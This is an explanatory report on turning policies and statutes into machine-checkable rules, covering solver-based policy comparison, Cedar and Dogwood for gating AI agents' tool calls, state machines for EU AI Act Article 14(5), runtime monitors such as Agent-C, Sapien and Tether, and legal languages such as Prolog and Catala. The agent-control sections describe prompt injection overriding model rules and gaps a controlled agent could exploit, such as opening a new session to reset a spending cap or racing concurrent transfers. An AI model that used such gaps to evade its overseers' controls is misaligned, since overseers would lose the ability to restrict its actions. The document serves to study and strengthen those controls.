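The edit therefore loosened the policy. An order for 73 limited-edition items used to fail and now gets the discount. The reverse test, "old and not new", has no solution, so the new policy still allows everything the old one allowed. If neither test had a solution, the two policies would be equivalent.

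A table of cases doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no fact, so larger policies need a solver. But a purely Boolean solver can't reason about numbers. Suppose the new policy allowed the discount only for orders of more than 200 items without a limited edition. "New and not old" then reduces to "*H* and not *E* and not *Q*", and a Boolean solver would return a solution with *H* true and *Q* false, an order of more than 200 items but fewer than 50. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver also applies the rules of arithmetic, text and sets, so it rejects that order as impossible and proves that the new policy is no looser than the old one.

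An SMT solver can also check a single policy. For example, AWS describes checking whether a rule could ever let somebody other than the owner view a resource. For Cedar, Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that their translation into solver formulas misses no real difference between policies and raises no false alarms, and they designed it so that a solver can always reach an answer. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average in their tests. In one example, a developer merges a rule that stops interns from creating to-do lists into the rule that lets everyone create lists and see their own. The solver's output identifies a specific intern who can no longer see his own lists.

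The same method would catch a likely mistake in encoding Article 14(5). Suppose an encoder simplifies the exception from "*L* and *D*" to "*L*", exempting all police use. "New and not old" then becomes "*B* and *L* and not *D* and not *T*", which describes a police force acting on an unconfirmed match in a country whose law does not waive the check. But the solver finds this only because the old version encoded the exception correctly, so it would miss the same mistake in a first version.

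### How vendors use this for agents

Amazon's AgentCore Policy applies Cedar to agents. AWS describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that blocks every call unless a rule permits it. When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would never allow. AWS argues that the check should sit outside the language model because instructions hidden in a document or web page can override any rules given to the model.

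Before the rules take effect, the service checks them for contradictions. One of AWS's examples permits refunds only for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", a condition nobody can satisfy, because the author wrote "and" instead of "or". In another, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while a second forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers. A forbid rule overrides a permit rule, so the first rule never has any effect.

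In AWS's discount policy, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. A refund cap can safely rely on the amount in the call, because the tool pays out that same amount. But an order quantity describes something outside the call, so if the model reports 50 items for an order of 40, the rule grants the discount unless another system checks the number. For the same reason, the reviewers' names in the Article 14(5) rule should come from the system in which people confirm matches, not from the agent.

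Amazon's Automated Reasoning policies, part of its Bedrock Guardrails service, check a model's text rather than its actions. A language model turns a document, such as a company's leave policy, into variables and logical rules. When a chatbot tells an employee that she qualifies for leave, a model translates the exchange into values for those variables, and a solver checks whether the answer agrees with the rules. If the translation turns "since last spring" into the wrong number of months, the solver checks the wrong claim, even though its logic is correct.

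AWS announced a more ambitious service, Greenlight, in December 2026, and it is still in preview. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that a language model drafts policies from a company's procedures, security standards and logs. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and any path to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. LoanLogics, which sells software for auditing mortgages, wants to use the service to check its agents against the thousands of policies lenders must follow. Delta Air Lines plans to use it for airline policies.

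CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) reports mixed assessments of the service from outside analysts. Frank Dickson of Dickson Research considers it real progress that the service checks rules before they reach an agent. According to Dickson, it searches possible orders of tool calls for one that breaks a rule, and its rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, so it goes beyond stateless tests. But the proofs assume that tools return correct results. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof does not cover the error. A rule written for one spelling of a value also does not cover another. In the Article 14(5) rule, "Anna" and "anna" could pass as two reviewers if both spellings were on the qualified list. More broadly, Dickson says mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. Shashi Bellamkonda of Infotech adds that a person still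 needs to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

NVIDIA's choice of Cedar is better evidence of the language's appeal than praise from Amazon, which developed it. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents, keeps each agent in an isolated environment. A supervisor outside that environment checks the agent's requests and, according to NVIDIA, can let the agent read through an interface but not write. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives three reasons for adopting Cedar: a program can always determine how two policies compare, the language is an open industry standard, and it offers a path to rules about time. The first reason fits the project's other work, since *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) uses the same kind of logic to reason about changes to the permissions of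 long-running agents.

The second reason is who controls the language. Cedar had already moved to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a neutral host for open-source projects, as InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* (2026) reports. NVIDIA contributed OpenShell to the same foundation in November 2026, according to CNCF (2026). These are an engineering team's reasons for choosing a language for access control, and they are little evidence of how well it would express a statute.

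### Sequences of requests

Raman's third reason points to the main weakness of stateless tests. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) says Cedar "looks at one request at a time". Suppose a rule allows payments of up to 1,000 euros and the company wants a person to approve anything above 10,000. An agent could send one recipient twelve payments of 900 euros, 10,800 in total, without a person's approval because each payment passes the rule. In RedMonk's *Access Control for Agentic Software Development with Bobby DeSimone* (2026), DeSimone, whose company Pomerium sells access-control software, calls for "temporal access control" that takes an agent's recent history into account.

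Defenders of stateless rules can reply that the application can supply history as a fact. If it passes the total already sent to the recipient, the rule can require that this total plus the new payment not exceed 10,000 euros. The twelfth payment then fails, even though the engine has no memory. The Cedar version of Article 14(5) works this way, with the application reducing the log of confirmations to two names. Cedar's context record is meant for such application-specific facts.

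The reply works for any history summarised in advance, but it moves the difficult part into application code that the solver does not examine. The solver treats the running total as an arbitrary number, so it cannot verify that the application adds it up correctly. The rule can also fail when two requests arrive together. After ten payments, both may read a total of 9,000 euros, and both pass. AWS evidently did not consider the reply sufficient for agents, since it has released Dogwood, a language whose rules can look back at earlier tool calls, and AgentCore Policy already supports it.

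## The case for finite state machines and other stateful rules

Advocates of stateful rules argue that most constraints people want on conduct concern sequences of events. A company may want a manager's approval before each sale, a limit on the day's payments, or no outside email once an agent has opened a confidential file. The AI Act requires a report after a serious incident. A rule engine can't check any of these from a single request.

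Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer who helped to launch Dogwood, gives an example with two rules. A refund may not exceed the purchase price, and each order may receive only one refund. The price rule is stateless, so on its own it would let an agent refund an 80-euro order five times, for a total of 400 euros. With both rules, the company can calculate the most it could pay out, even if an attacker controls the agent. But the one-refund rule works only if the engine has a record of which orders have already been refunded.

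### A state machine for Article 14(5)

A finite state machine keeps track of the past by moving between a fixed number of states. It has five parts, (*S*, *E*, *δ*, *s*₀, *A*):

- *S* is a finite set of states.
- *E* is a finite set of events.
- *δ* is the transition function, which gives the next state *δ*(*s*, *e*) for every state *s* and event *e*.
- *s*₀ is the start state.
- *A* is the set of allowed states, a subset of *S*.

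The machine begins in *s*₀, and each event *e*ₖ moves it from state *s*ₖ₋₁ to *s*ₖ = *δ*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ). A sequence of events complies with the rule if the machine never leaves *A*. To use the machine as a gate, the engine computes *δ*(*s*, *e*) from the current state *s* before event *e* happens. If the result lies outside *A*, the engine refuses the event and the machine stays in *s*.

Here is a first attempt at the two-person rule for a single identification. It assumes that the check applies and that the engine receives confirmations only from qualified people.

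| Current state | A reviewer confirms | The deployer acts |
|---|---|---|
| None (start) | One | Breach |
| One | Two | Breach |
| Two | Two | Two |
| Breach | Breach | Breach |

Every state except Breach is allowed. Breach leads only to itself, because a later confirmation does not undo an action already taken.

In the archive example, this machine gets the 10:10 request wrong. Anna's confirmation at 10:04 moves it to One, her repeat at 10:06 moves it to Two, and the agent may then publish. The encoder could give each reviewer a separate event and a separate state, such as "only Anna has confirmed". With 50 reviewers, the machine would have 53 states, and it would need another whenever the archive hired a new reviewer.

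No fixed machine works for every number of reviewers. Suppose a machine has 53 states and the archive has 60 reviewers. Then at least two reviewers, say Anna and Ben, must put the machine in the same state when they confirm first. If Ben confirms next, the machine reaches the same state whoever went first. But publication is lawful if Anna went first and unlawful if Ben did, since he would have confirmed twice, so the machine gets one of the two cases wrong.

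The solution is to store the first reviewer's name in a variable. An extended finite state machine, as WorldBuilder013 and Li (2026), in *HEXIS*, define it, has variables as well as states, and each transition has a guard, a Boolean test on those variables. The corrected machine needs one variable, *first*:

| Current state | Event | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *x* confirms | – | One, and store *x* as *first* |
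| One | *x* confirms | *x* = *first* | One |
| One | *x* confirms | *x* ≠ *first* | Two |
| Two | *x* confirms | – | Two |
| None or One | The deployer acts | – | Breach |
| Two | The deployer acts | – | Two |
| Breach | Any | – | Breach |

An unlawful and a lawful sequence now give different results:

- Anna, Anna, publish: None → One → One → Breach
- Anna, Anna, Ben, publish: None → One → One → Two → Two

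When used as a gate, the engine refuses the 10:10 request and stays in One, so Ben can still complete the check at 10:12. An auditor can also run the same table over last month's log. If the caption went out at 10:10, the machine ends in Breach.

Each identification needs its own copy of the machine. Otherwise, two people who confirmed one politician's face would also unlock a caption about a different politician. The exception for police and border authorities remains a stateless test, which determines whether the engine starts a machine.

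Because the table needs an entry for every event in every state, it also exposes questions the law leaves open. Suppose Anna withdraws her confirmation at 10:13, after Ben has given his. Article 14(5) does not mention withdrawals. If the encoder decides that a withdrawal cancels a confirmation, one stored name is no longer enough, because the machine has to record that Ben's confirmation remains.

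Stateful rules make decisions harder to audit. The auditor can no longer rerun a decision from one log entry and needs every confirmation since the match, in the right order.

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Some monitors watch a system's actions one at a time and can intervene only by halting the system. Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". A rule is a safety property if every sequence of actions that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which no later action can make the sequence compliant. Formally, if *P* is the set of compliant sequences and *σ* is not in *P*, then some finite prefix of *σ* has no continuation in *P*.

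A monitor has to act on the system's behavior so far. If it halts a system that could still have complied, it is stricter than the rule, but if it waits until compliance is impossible, it catches only violations that reach that point. The two-person rule is a safety property because the breach occurs at publication. Spending caps and Brooker's refund rules are also safety properties.

No finite log can show a violation of the rule "Report every serious incident eventually." Suppose a provider learns of an incident on 1 March and still hasn't reported it on 1 September. A report on 2 September would satisfy the rule, so the log does not yet contain a violation, and the same is true on every later day. Computer scientists call this a liveness property, meaning that something good has to happen at some point and any finite log can be continued so that it does.

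A deadline turns the duty into a safety property. Under the 15-day limit in Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider in this example has until 16 March. If no report has been filed by the end of that day, no later log entry can restore compliance. A machine can detect this if it stores the date the provider became aware of the incident and treats the passing of each day as an event. Without those daily events, it would never detect the breach, because a missing report adds nothing to the log.

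Detecting a missed deadline is easier than preventing one. A monitor can block a payment, but it can't write a report or keep the deadline from passing. It can only warn the provider on day 14, or block something else the provider wants, such as the release of a new version, until the provider submits the report.

In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described more powerful monitors called edit automata, which can also suppress actions and insert new ones. Suppose every payment must eventually have an entry in the ledger. A halting monitor can't enforce this, because a payment without an entry may still get one. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the agent submits the entry and then release both together. This fails if the agent needs the bank's confirmation number to write the entry, since each step then waits for the other. The automaton can't hold back an incident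 that needs a report, because the incident has already happened. It would have to insert the report itself, for example by sending a prepared draft on day 14, which a regulator might not accept.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) note in *Tether* that a monitor following one sequence at a time cannot precisely guarantee rules that compare several sequences. A ban on treating female job applicants worse than equally qualified men is probably the most familiar legal example. The monitor cannot check this ban from the log of one woman's application, because the log does not contain the answer an equally qualified man would have received.

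### Dogwood

AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 as an extension of Cedar. Every Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, and default deny and "forbid overrides permit" still apply. Dogwood adds conditions that begin with "when temporal" and test the agent's earlier tool calls. The engine records each call as a request event. It then records the result as a response event if the call goes through, or an error event if a rule denies it.

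The operators come from metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when events happened and what values they carried. The table combines the operators that InfoQ lists with those in AWS's *Temporal policies*, the guide to using Dogwood in AgentCore. The examples are invented.

| Operator | What it tests within a time window | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formerly | Whether a matching event happened | A manager approved this sale |
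| Since | Whether a condition has held since an earlier event | No one has changed the order since its approval |
| Count | How many matching events happened | At most three refunds |
| Count distinct | How many different values those events had | At least two different reviewers |
| Sum | The total of a number in those events | Transfers of at most $5,000 |

Counting distinct values suits Article 14(5), because the rule can look for two different reviewers itself instead of leaving that to the application.

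AWS gives an example in which an agent may sell shares only if a matching approval occurred within the previous hour. The rule looks for a response to an approval request that concerns the same resource, the same stock and the same number of shares, and whose result was "approved". Suppose a manager approves the sale of 100 shares at 14:00, and the agent then makes four requests:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
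|---|---|---|
| 14:40, sell 100 shares | Allow | The approval matches and is 40 minutes old |
| 14:45, sell 150 shares | Refuse | The number of shares differs |
| 14:50, sell 100 shares again | Allow | The same approval still matches |
| 15:10, sell 100 shares | Refuse | The approval is more than an hour old |

The manager probably did not intend to allow the 14:50 sale. The "formerly" operator checks that an approval exists but does not use it up, so one approval covers any number of identical sales within the hour. An author who wants to allow only one sale has to add a rule that counts sales. The count includes the request under review, so the rule must forbid a count above one, since forbidding a count above zero would block every sale.

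InfoQ describes another AWS example, in which a policy caps total transfers at $5,000 and an agent submits three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the policy sums responses, the total is zero because no transfer has finished yet, so the engine allows all three and $6,000 leaves the account. Changing one word makes the policy sum requests instead. The running totals are then $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, so the engine refuses the third transfer. Summing requests is safer, although a transfer that later fails at the bank would presumably still count toward the cap.

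Dogwood partly supports the defenders of stateless rules, who said that an application could supply history as a fact. Its interpreter turns each temporal condition into a field in Cedar's context record, fills in the field from the log, and passes the record to Cedar for a decision. The summary of the history now appears in the policy, where a reviewer can read it, instead of in application code. However, Cedar's automated analysis no longer covers those conditions.

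The rules also depend on a trustworthy log. InfoQ reports that whoever runs Dogwood has to authenticate the events, secure the timestamps and store the history durably. In AgentCore, the history covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's ID. AWS documents several consequences and limits:

- A new session starts every count again from zero. An agent that can choose its own session ID can therefore get around a $5,000 cap by opening a new session.
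- If somebody adds or updates a temporal policy, all open sessions under that engine end. The next session has no history, so the manager has to approve a pending sale again.
- A condition can look back at most 24 hours.
- An engine can have at most 25 temporal policies, each with up to three temporal operators.

For the archive, Anna's and Ben's confirmations count only if they reach the gateway under the same session ID as the agent's request. If both confirm a match on Friday, the agent can't rely on their confirmations on Monday, although Article 14(5) sets no expiry date. The 15-day reporting limit is also longer than the 24-hour window. And because the engine evaluates its conditions only when a request arrives, it would not detect a provider that did nothing.

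According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. Schneider's result implies that refusing tool calls will not be enough to enforce them.

### Storing the whole history: Agent-C

Other researchers have built stateful engines for agents that differ mainly in what they store. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which records the inputs and outputs of every call, along with relevant data held by the tools, such as who owns an order. Before a call runs, an SMT solver checks whether the history plus the new call would satisfy the rules. In one example, an agent may look up an order only after it has identified the customer by email, and only if that customer owns the order. If the model proposes a forbidden call, Agent-C makes it generate another, and the model often then carries out the missing step.

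The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Conformance measures how well agents follow the policies, and utility is the share of tasks they complete while following them.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with it | Utility without it | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
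| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Open-weight models averaged 37.8% conformance without a safeguard. The average rose to 73.8% with DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the reviewer, to 82.3% with AgentSpec, and to 100% with Agent-C. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) describes AgentSpec's rules as combining a triggering event, conditions and a response, such as asking the user to confirm.

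Agent-C never runs a call that its solver rejects, so its 100% conformance follows from the design as long as the formal rules match the benchmark's policies. The gain in utility is more informative, because one might expect an agent to finish fewer tasks when an engine blocks some of its calls. Both models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules without enforcement.

### Storing a position and some values: Sapien and HEXIS

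*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents state as a position in an automaton plus stored values, much like the corrected machine for Article 14(5). A language model writes a new policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. It normally does this before the agent reads anything else, so a malicious web page cannot change the rules. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy makes the agent read the list of invoices first, then fixes the payee as Acme and requires the amount to match the invoice.

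Sometimes the engine can't determine at first which part of a task an action belongs to. Suppose the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and it begins by searching the inbox twice. Either search could belong to either job, so Sapien stores both possibilities. When the agent forwards a message, only one possibility has an Acme invoice in the right place, so the engine discards the other.

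The evaluation used AgentDojo, which has 97 mostly short tasks, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer ones. Across four models, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer AgentDojo tasks than unrestricted agents. On the full Toolathlon set, which the team ran only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien came within 4% of the unrestricted success rate. The team also ran 20 randomly chosen Toolathlon tasks with all four models, and agents under Sapien succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 for unrestricted agents.

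To measure security, the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared the policy with a list of permitted tools, also written for each task. The last two columns give the share of attacks ruled out.

| Benchmark | Attacks per model | Tool list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
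| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The gap is wider on Toolathlon because the researchers wrote attack goals that misuse tools the task needs, and a tool list has to permit those tools. However, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of state, because the tool list ignores a call's arguments as well as the calls before it. A stateless rule that fixed the payee would have blocked some of the same attacks.

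On each benchmark, more than four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, such as what a message says, which fixed predicates can't judge. Sapien refers some of these questions to a language model. It can't block an attacker from persuading the agent to stop working, because this involves no forbidden call. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. Most of the extra time went into writing the policy, while a deterministic check took less than a millisecond.

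HEXIS also stores a position and some values, but its machine directs the agent as well as restricting it. WorldBuilder013 and Li use a language model to compile a "skill", a document that tells an agent how to do a type of task, into an extended finite state machine. In each state, the agent's model or a tool does one piece of work and receives only the variables the state declares. The software then tests the guards and selects the next state. If a check fails, for example, the machine can go straight to a revision step, whereas a model following written instructions might report the failure and stop.

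The compiler can verify that a required step is unavoidable by removing every state that performs it and checking whether the machine can still reach a successful end. The same test works for Article 14(5), where every path to publication ends in Breach once the state Two is removed.

WorldBuilder013 and Li tested HEXIS on spreadsheets, mathematics, data analysis and questions about long documents, using four models for each. They compared it with giving the model the same skill as text. HEXIS had a higher success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and model and tied in the other, with an average gain of 16.2 percentage points. Gains were 31.4 to 38.0 points in mathematics but only 1.9 to 4.0 in data analysis, where models given the text already did well. In mathematics, the share of runs that met every mechanically checkable requirement rose from 23.1–79.3%, depending on the model,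 to 91.7–100%.

In a further test, the models received the finished state machine as a prompt and had to follow it themselves. Success fell by 16.8 points on average and compliance by 28.0, so describing the right order of steps to a model was much less effective than having software enforce it. The test sets were small, with 51 to 121 tasks each, and the skills describe how to do a job well rather than what the law prohibits.

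### Storing labels: Tether

When an agent can run any command on a computer, the tool's name reveals little about what the agent is doing, because a single command may start a script that reads files and contacts other machines. Sistla and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, therefore attach the state to the data. Their system, Tether, stores a sensitivity label for each file, a label for whatever the agent has read so far, and the agent's current level of privilege. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network requests. It then uses the computer's low-level operations to infer what the command did, and makes the effects real only if the policy permits all of them. Like an edit automaton, it can suppress an action and let the agent continue.

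Suppose a status report is public and an inventory is confidential. The agent may upload the report to an outside site. If it then copies the inventory into the report, the report's label changes to confidential, and the same upload command now fails. A stateless rule that checked only the command would treat both uploads the same way. The label also follows the data through any number of copies. According to Sistla and colleagues, someone writing a rule over a log of events has to reconstruct the data's path and can cover only a fixed number of steps.

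The evaluation used recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Some runs contained only the assigned task, and others also contained a harmful one. The baseline was Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed commands.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
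| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, with Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not called for, which a company might want to stop anyway. Another 17 involved commands, such as a search through every file, that open secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents.

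The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require somebody to read the content, for example to recognise a malicious change to a file that the agent was allowed to edit. Many others involve databases or background processes, which Tether can block but not yet follow in detail. The researchers refined their policy by testing drafts on the benchmarks' recordings, so the results do not show how well it would work on tasks that were not used to refine it.

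## The case for languages built for legal text

To write a decision tree, a Boolean expression or a state machine, the encoder first works out what a provision amounts to and then writes down the result. The Boolean expression for Article 14(5) puts the rule and its exception on one line, and a reader who saw only that line could not tell which part was which. Designers of legal languages argue that an encoding should keep the statute's own arrangement. They point to four kinds of structure that the simpler formats flatten:

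- **General rules with exceptions.** An American who sells a home can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from taxable income, but the limit is $500,000 for certain married couples.
- **Duties and permissions.** An adult must pay taxes, while somebody with a licence may drive. A predicate that comes out true does not distinguish "must" from "may".
- **Definitions that count one thing as another.** Somebody who has signed a contract counts as an employee, and employees may enter the office.
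- **Duties that arise when somebody breaks another duty.** A cottage must not have a dog, but a cottage that has one anyway must also have a warning sign.

The tax example comes from section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code. Versions of the other three appear in Wiles (2026), *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

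In 1983, a group at Imperial College London translated much of Britain's new nationality law into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result. Sadri, then a student, encoded about 50 of the act's 73 pages as about 500 rules in two months, without expert legal help.

Section 1(1) makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect a British citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a British citizen or is settled in the country. In simplified form, the Prolog version is:

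```
citizen(X) :-
    born_in_uk(X, Date),
    on_or_after_commencement(Date),
    parent(Z, X),
    qualifies(Z, Date).

qualifies(Z, Date) :- citizen_on(Z, Date).
qualifies(Z, Date) :- settled_in_uk(Z, Date).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". Two rules with the same conclusion work as an "or", so a parent can qualify under either rule. Prolog works backwards from a question. To determine whether Peter is a citizen, it finds a rule whose conclusion is citizenship and tries to establish each condition in turn. If no rule settles a condition, the program prompts the user for the answer, and the user can type "why" to see which rule uses it.

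Suppose Peter was born in the UK in May 1983 and his father is William. The program has to establish whether William was a citizen at that time, so it checks section 11. Section 11(1) made most existing citizens with a right to live in the UK British citizens on 1 January 1983, but section 11(2) excludes some. Sergot and colleagues wrote the exclusion as a separate predicate, "prevented by 11(2)", and added "not prevented by 11(2)" to the conditions of the general rule.

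Prolog interprets this "not" as negation as failure: "not *Q*" holds if every attempt to prove *Q* fails. William is therefore a citizen unless the program can prove that section 11(2) excludes him. This is convenient for exceptions, since nobody has to rule out each one separately, but it treats anything the program cannot prove as false. Robert Kowalski, who co-wrote the program, points out in *The Treatment* that negation as failure in effect turns "if" into "if and only if", whether or not the legislature intended that. If another statute also granted citizenship, the program would deny it to everyone who qualified only under that statute.

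Section 1(2), on abandoned babies, shows how this can reverse the law. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A natural first encoding grants citizenship if the program cannot show that the baby has no qualifying parent. Suppose nobody knows who the parents are:

1. The program tries to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent and fails.
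2. It treats this failure as proof that the baby has no qualifying parent.
3. It concludes that the contrary has been shown, and refuses citizenship.

The act requires the opposite result. Sergot and colleagues therefore had their program conclude that the baby has no qualifying parent only once somebody has identified both the mother and the father and neither qualifies. Defining every way a parent might fail to be a citizen would have taken too many rules, so they compromised by having the program ask the user.

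The same mistake is possible in a rule about AI oversight. If an encoder wrote that a reviewer is competent unless the records show otherwise, the engine would accept any reviewer it had no records on.

### Defeasible rules and priorities

In the encoding of section 11, the general rule has to mention its exception. If Parliament added another exception in a new subsection, the encoder would have to edit the existing rules to include it. Defeasible logic avoids this. A defeasible rule holds unless an exception of higher priority applies, and the encoder states the priorities separately. For Article 14(5), the rules could be:

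- *r*₁: the action rests on a biometric match ⇒ two people must confirm it
- *r*₂: the use is exempt and the law considers the check disproportionate ⇒ two people need not confirm it
- *r*₂ > *r*₁

A conclusion follows if the conditions of at least one rule supporting it hold and every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion ranks below an applicable supporting rule. In the archive example, only *r*₁ applies, so two people must confirm the politician's identity. For a police force whose national law waives the check, both rules apply and *r*₂ prevails. Without the third line, the two rules would block each other and neither conclusion would follow.

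### Catala's default rules

Catala is an open-source language for turning statutes into programs. It is based on default logic, a close relative of defeasible logic. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (*Catala*, 2021) chose this logic because the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had argued that a version of it with priorities suits statutes best. They intend the language for areas such as tax and benefits, where the law describes a calculation and leaves little to judgement.

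Every value in a Catala program can have a general definition and exceptions to it. In slightly simplified notation, this is:

⟨*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ | *p* : *c*⟩

Here *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the exceptions, *p* is the condition of the general rule, and *c* is its result. The program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program returns that exception's result. If none applies and *p* is true, it returns *c*. If two or more apply, it stops with a conflict error.

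*CUTECat* (2024), a paper on testing Catala programs, uses a simplified income tax with a general rate of 20% and an exception for incomes of up to $10,000. Suppose the exception sets a rate of 10%, and a second exception sets a rate of 15% for families with at least three children.

| Income | Children | Exceptions that apply | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 1 | None | $8,000 |
| $9,000 | 1 | Low income | $900 |
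| $40,000 | 3 | Large family | $6,000 |
| $9,000 | 3 | Both | Conflict error |

A decision table with the FIRST hit policy would have applied whichever rate came first in the table to the last family, and probably nobody would have noticed that the law did not settle which rate applied. In Catala, the encoder has to settle this explicitly, for example by making the low-income rate an exception to the large-family rate, in which case the family pays $900. Merigoux and colleagues regard any such conflict as a sign of either a programming error or a serious flaw in the law.

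The error appears only when somebody runs a case that triggers it. A table with the UNIQUE hit policy is stricter because a checker can find overlapping rows before anyone uses the table. *CUTECat* narrows this difference with concolic execution, which generates test cases to reach different paths through a program.

### What Catala's developers found in French benefits

Merigoux and colleagues encoded the whole calculation of French family benefits, which depend mainly on a household's children, income and location. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. The program has about 1,500 lines, including the legal text.

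They ran test cases through both their program and the government's online simulator, and the results agreed. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so for that case they read its source code, which is part of the open-source project OpenFisca. They found that the code left out an article exempting families with a single child in overseas territories from the income cap, which the tests had missed. OpenFisca's developers corrected the code after the researchers reported the error.

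A larger project covered housing benefits, and *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) calls the resulting program the biggest written in Catala so far. The program compares people's ages with limits in three articles of law, and such comparisons can be ambiguous. For example, somebody born on 29 February 2008 might turn 18 on 28 February or 1 March 2026. The researchers built a library that makes the rule for rounding such dates explicit and used it to correct the program.

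Researchers could not see the source code that French authorities use to calculate housing benefits, so for *Rules, Computation and Politics* they replicated the calculation and interviewed the officials who write housing law. The paper reports that developers translating the law make small, unnoticed choices, which it groups into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". It also reports that nobody in the ministries had an overview of the whole field, and that errors in published legal texts were a normal part of the work. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), these findings came from legal analysis and interviews, not from comparing outputs. They therefore do not show how many households receive the wrong amount.

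Both programs are researchers' replicas of calculations that French authorities already perform with other software. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* announces the French tax administration's move to a new system, but that move involves a different tool called Mlang. Mlang compiles the administration's existing tax code, and it passed all 476 usable official tests for 2018. This result is evidence that a modern compiler can reproduce an official calculation, but not that a language with exceptions makes the law easier to encode.

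### LegalRuleML, FLINT and PROLEG

LegalRuleML is a standard for exchanging legal rules between programs. Its labels can show whether a rule imposes a duty or grants a permission, which article it comes from, and which other rule it overrides. DAPRECO, a formal version of parts of the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), uses LegalRuleML. Wiles notes that the standard does not define which duties follow from a set of facts, so a user needs a separate logic for that. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) cites earlier work that translated LegalRuleML into a version of defeasible logic covering duties and permissions.

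Dutch researchers developed FLINT, which describes law as a set of acts that change people's legal positions. For each act, the encoder records who may perform it, towards whom and under what conditions, and which facts and duties it creates or ends. For instance, when somebody applies for a permit, the authority acquires a duty to decide, and its decision ends that duty. This resembles a state machine, except that one party owes each duty to another.

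PROLEG builds on Prolog and a Japanese theory of how judges decide civil cases when some facts remain uncertain. It separates general rules from exceptions and accounts for who has to prove what. If a defendant relies on an exception but does not prove it, a court treats the exception as not established. Negation as failure therefore gives the result a judge would reach, which it did not do in the case of the abandoned baby. PROLEG also draws a diagram of its reasoning that marks each condition as met or failed. In one example, a bank keeps using a customer's data for marketing after the customer withdraws consent, and the diagram ends in a failure mark because the bank no longer has a lawful basis.

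### Duties that follow a breach

Lawyers and logicians call a duty that applies because somebody has broken another one a contrary-to-duty obligation. A standard example, which Wiles adapts from earlier work by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, concerns the rules for a cottage:

1. There must be no fence and no dog.
2. If there is a dog, there must be a fence and a warning sign.

Let *d* mean that the cottage has a dog, *f* that it has a fence and *w* that it has a warning sign. A plain Boolean encoding joins the two rules with "and":

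*comply* = (not *f* and not *d*) and (not *d* or (*f* and *w*))

The first bracket can be true only if *d* is false, in which case the second bracket is also true. The expression therefore reduces to "not *f* and not *d*", which omits the second rule and the warning sign. An owner whose dog runs loose gets the same result as one who has put up a fence and a sign.

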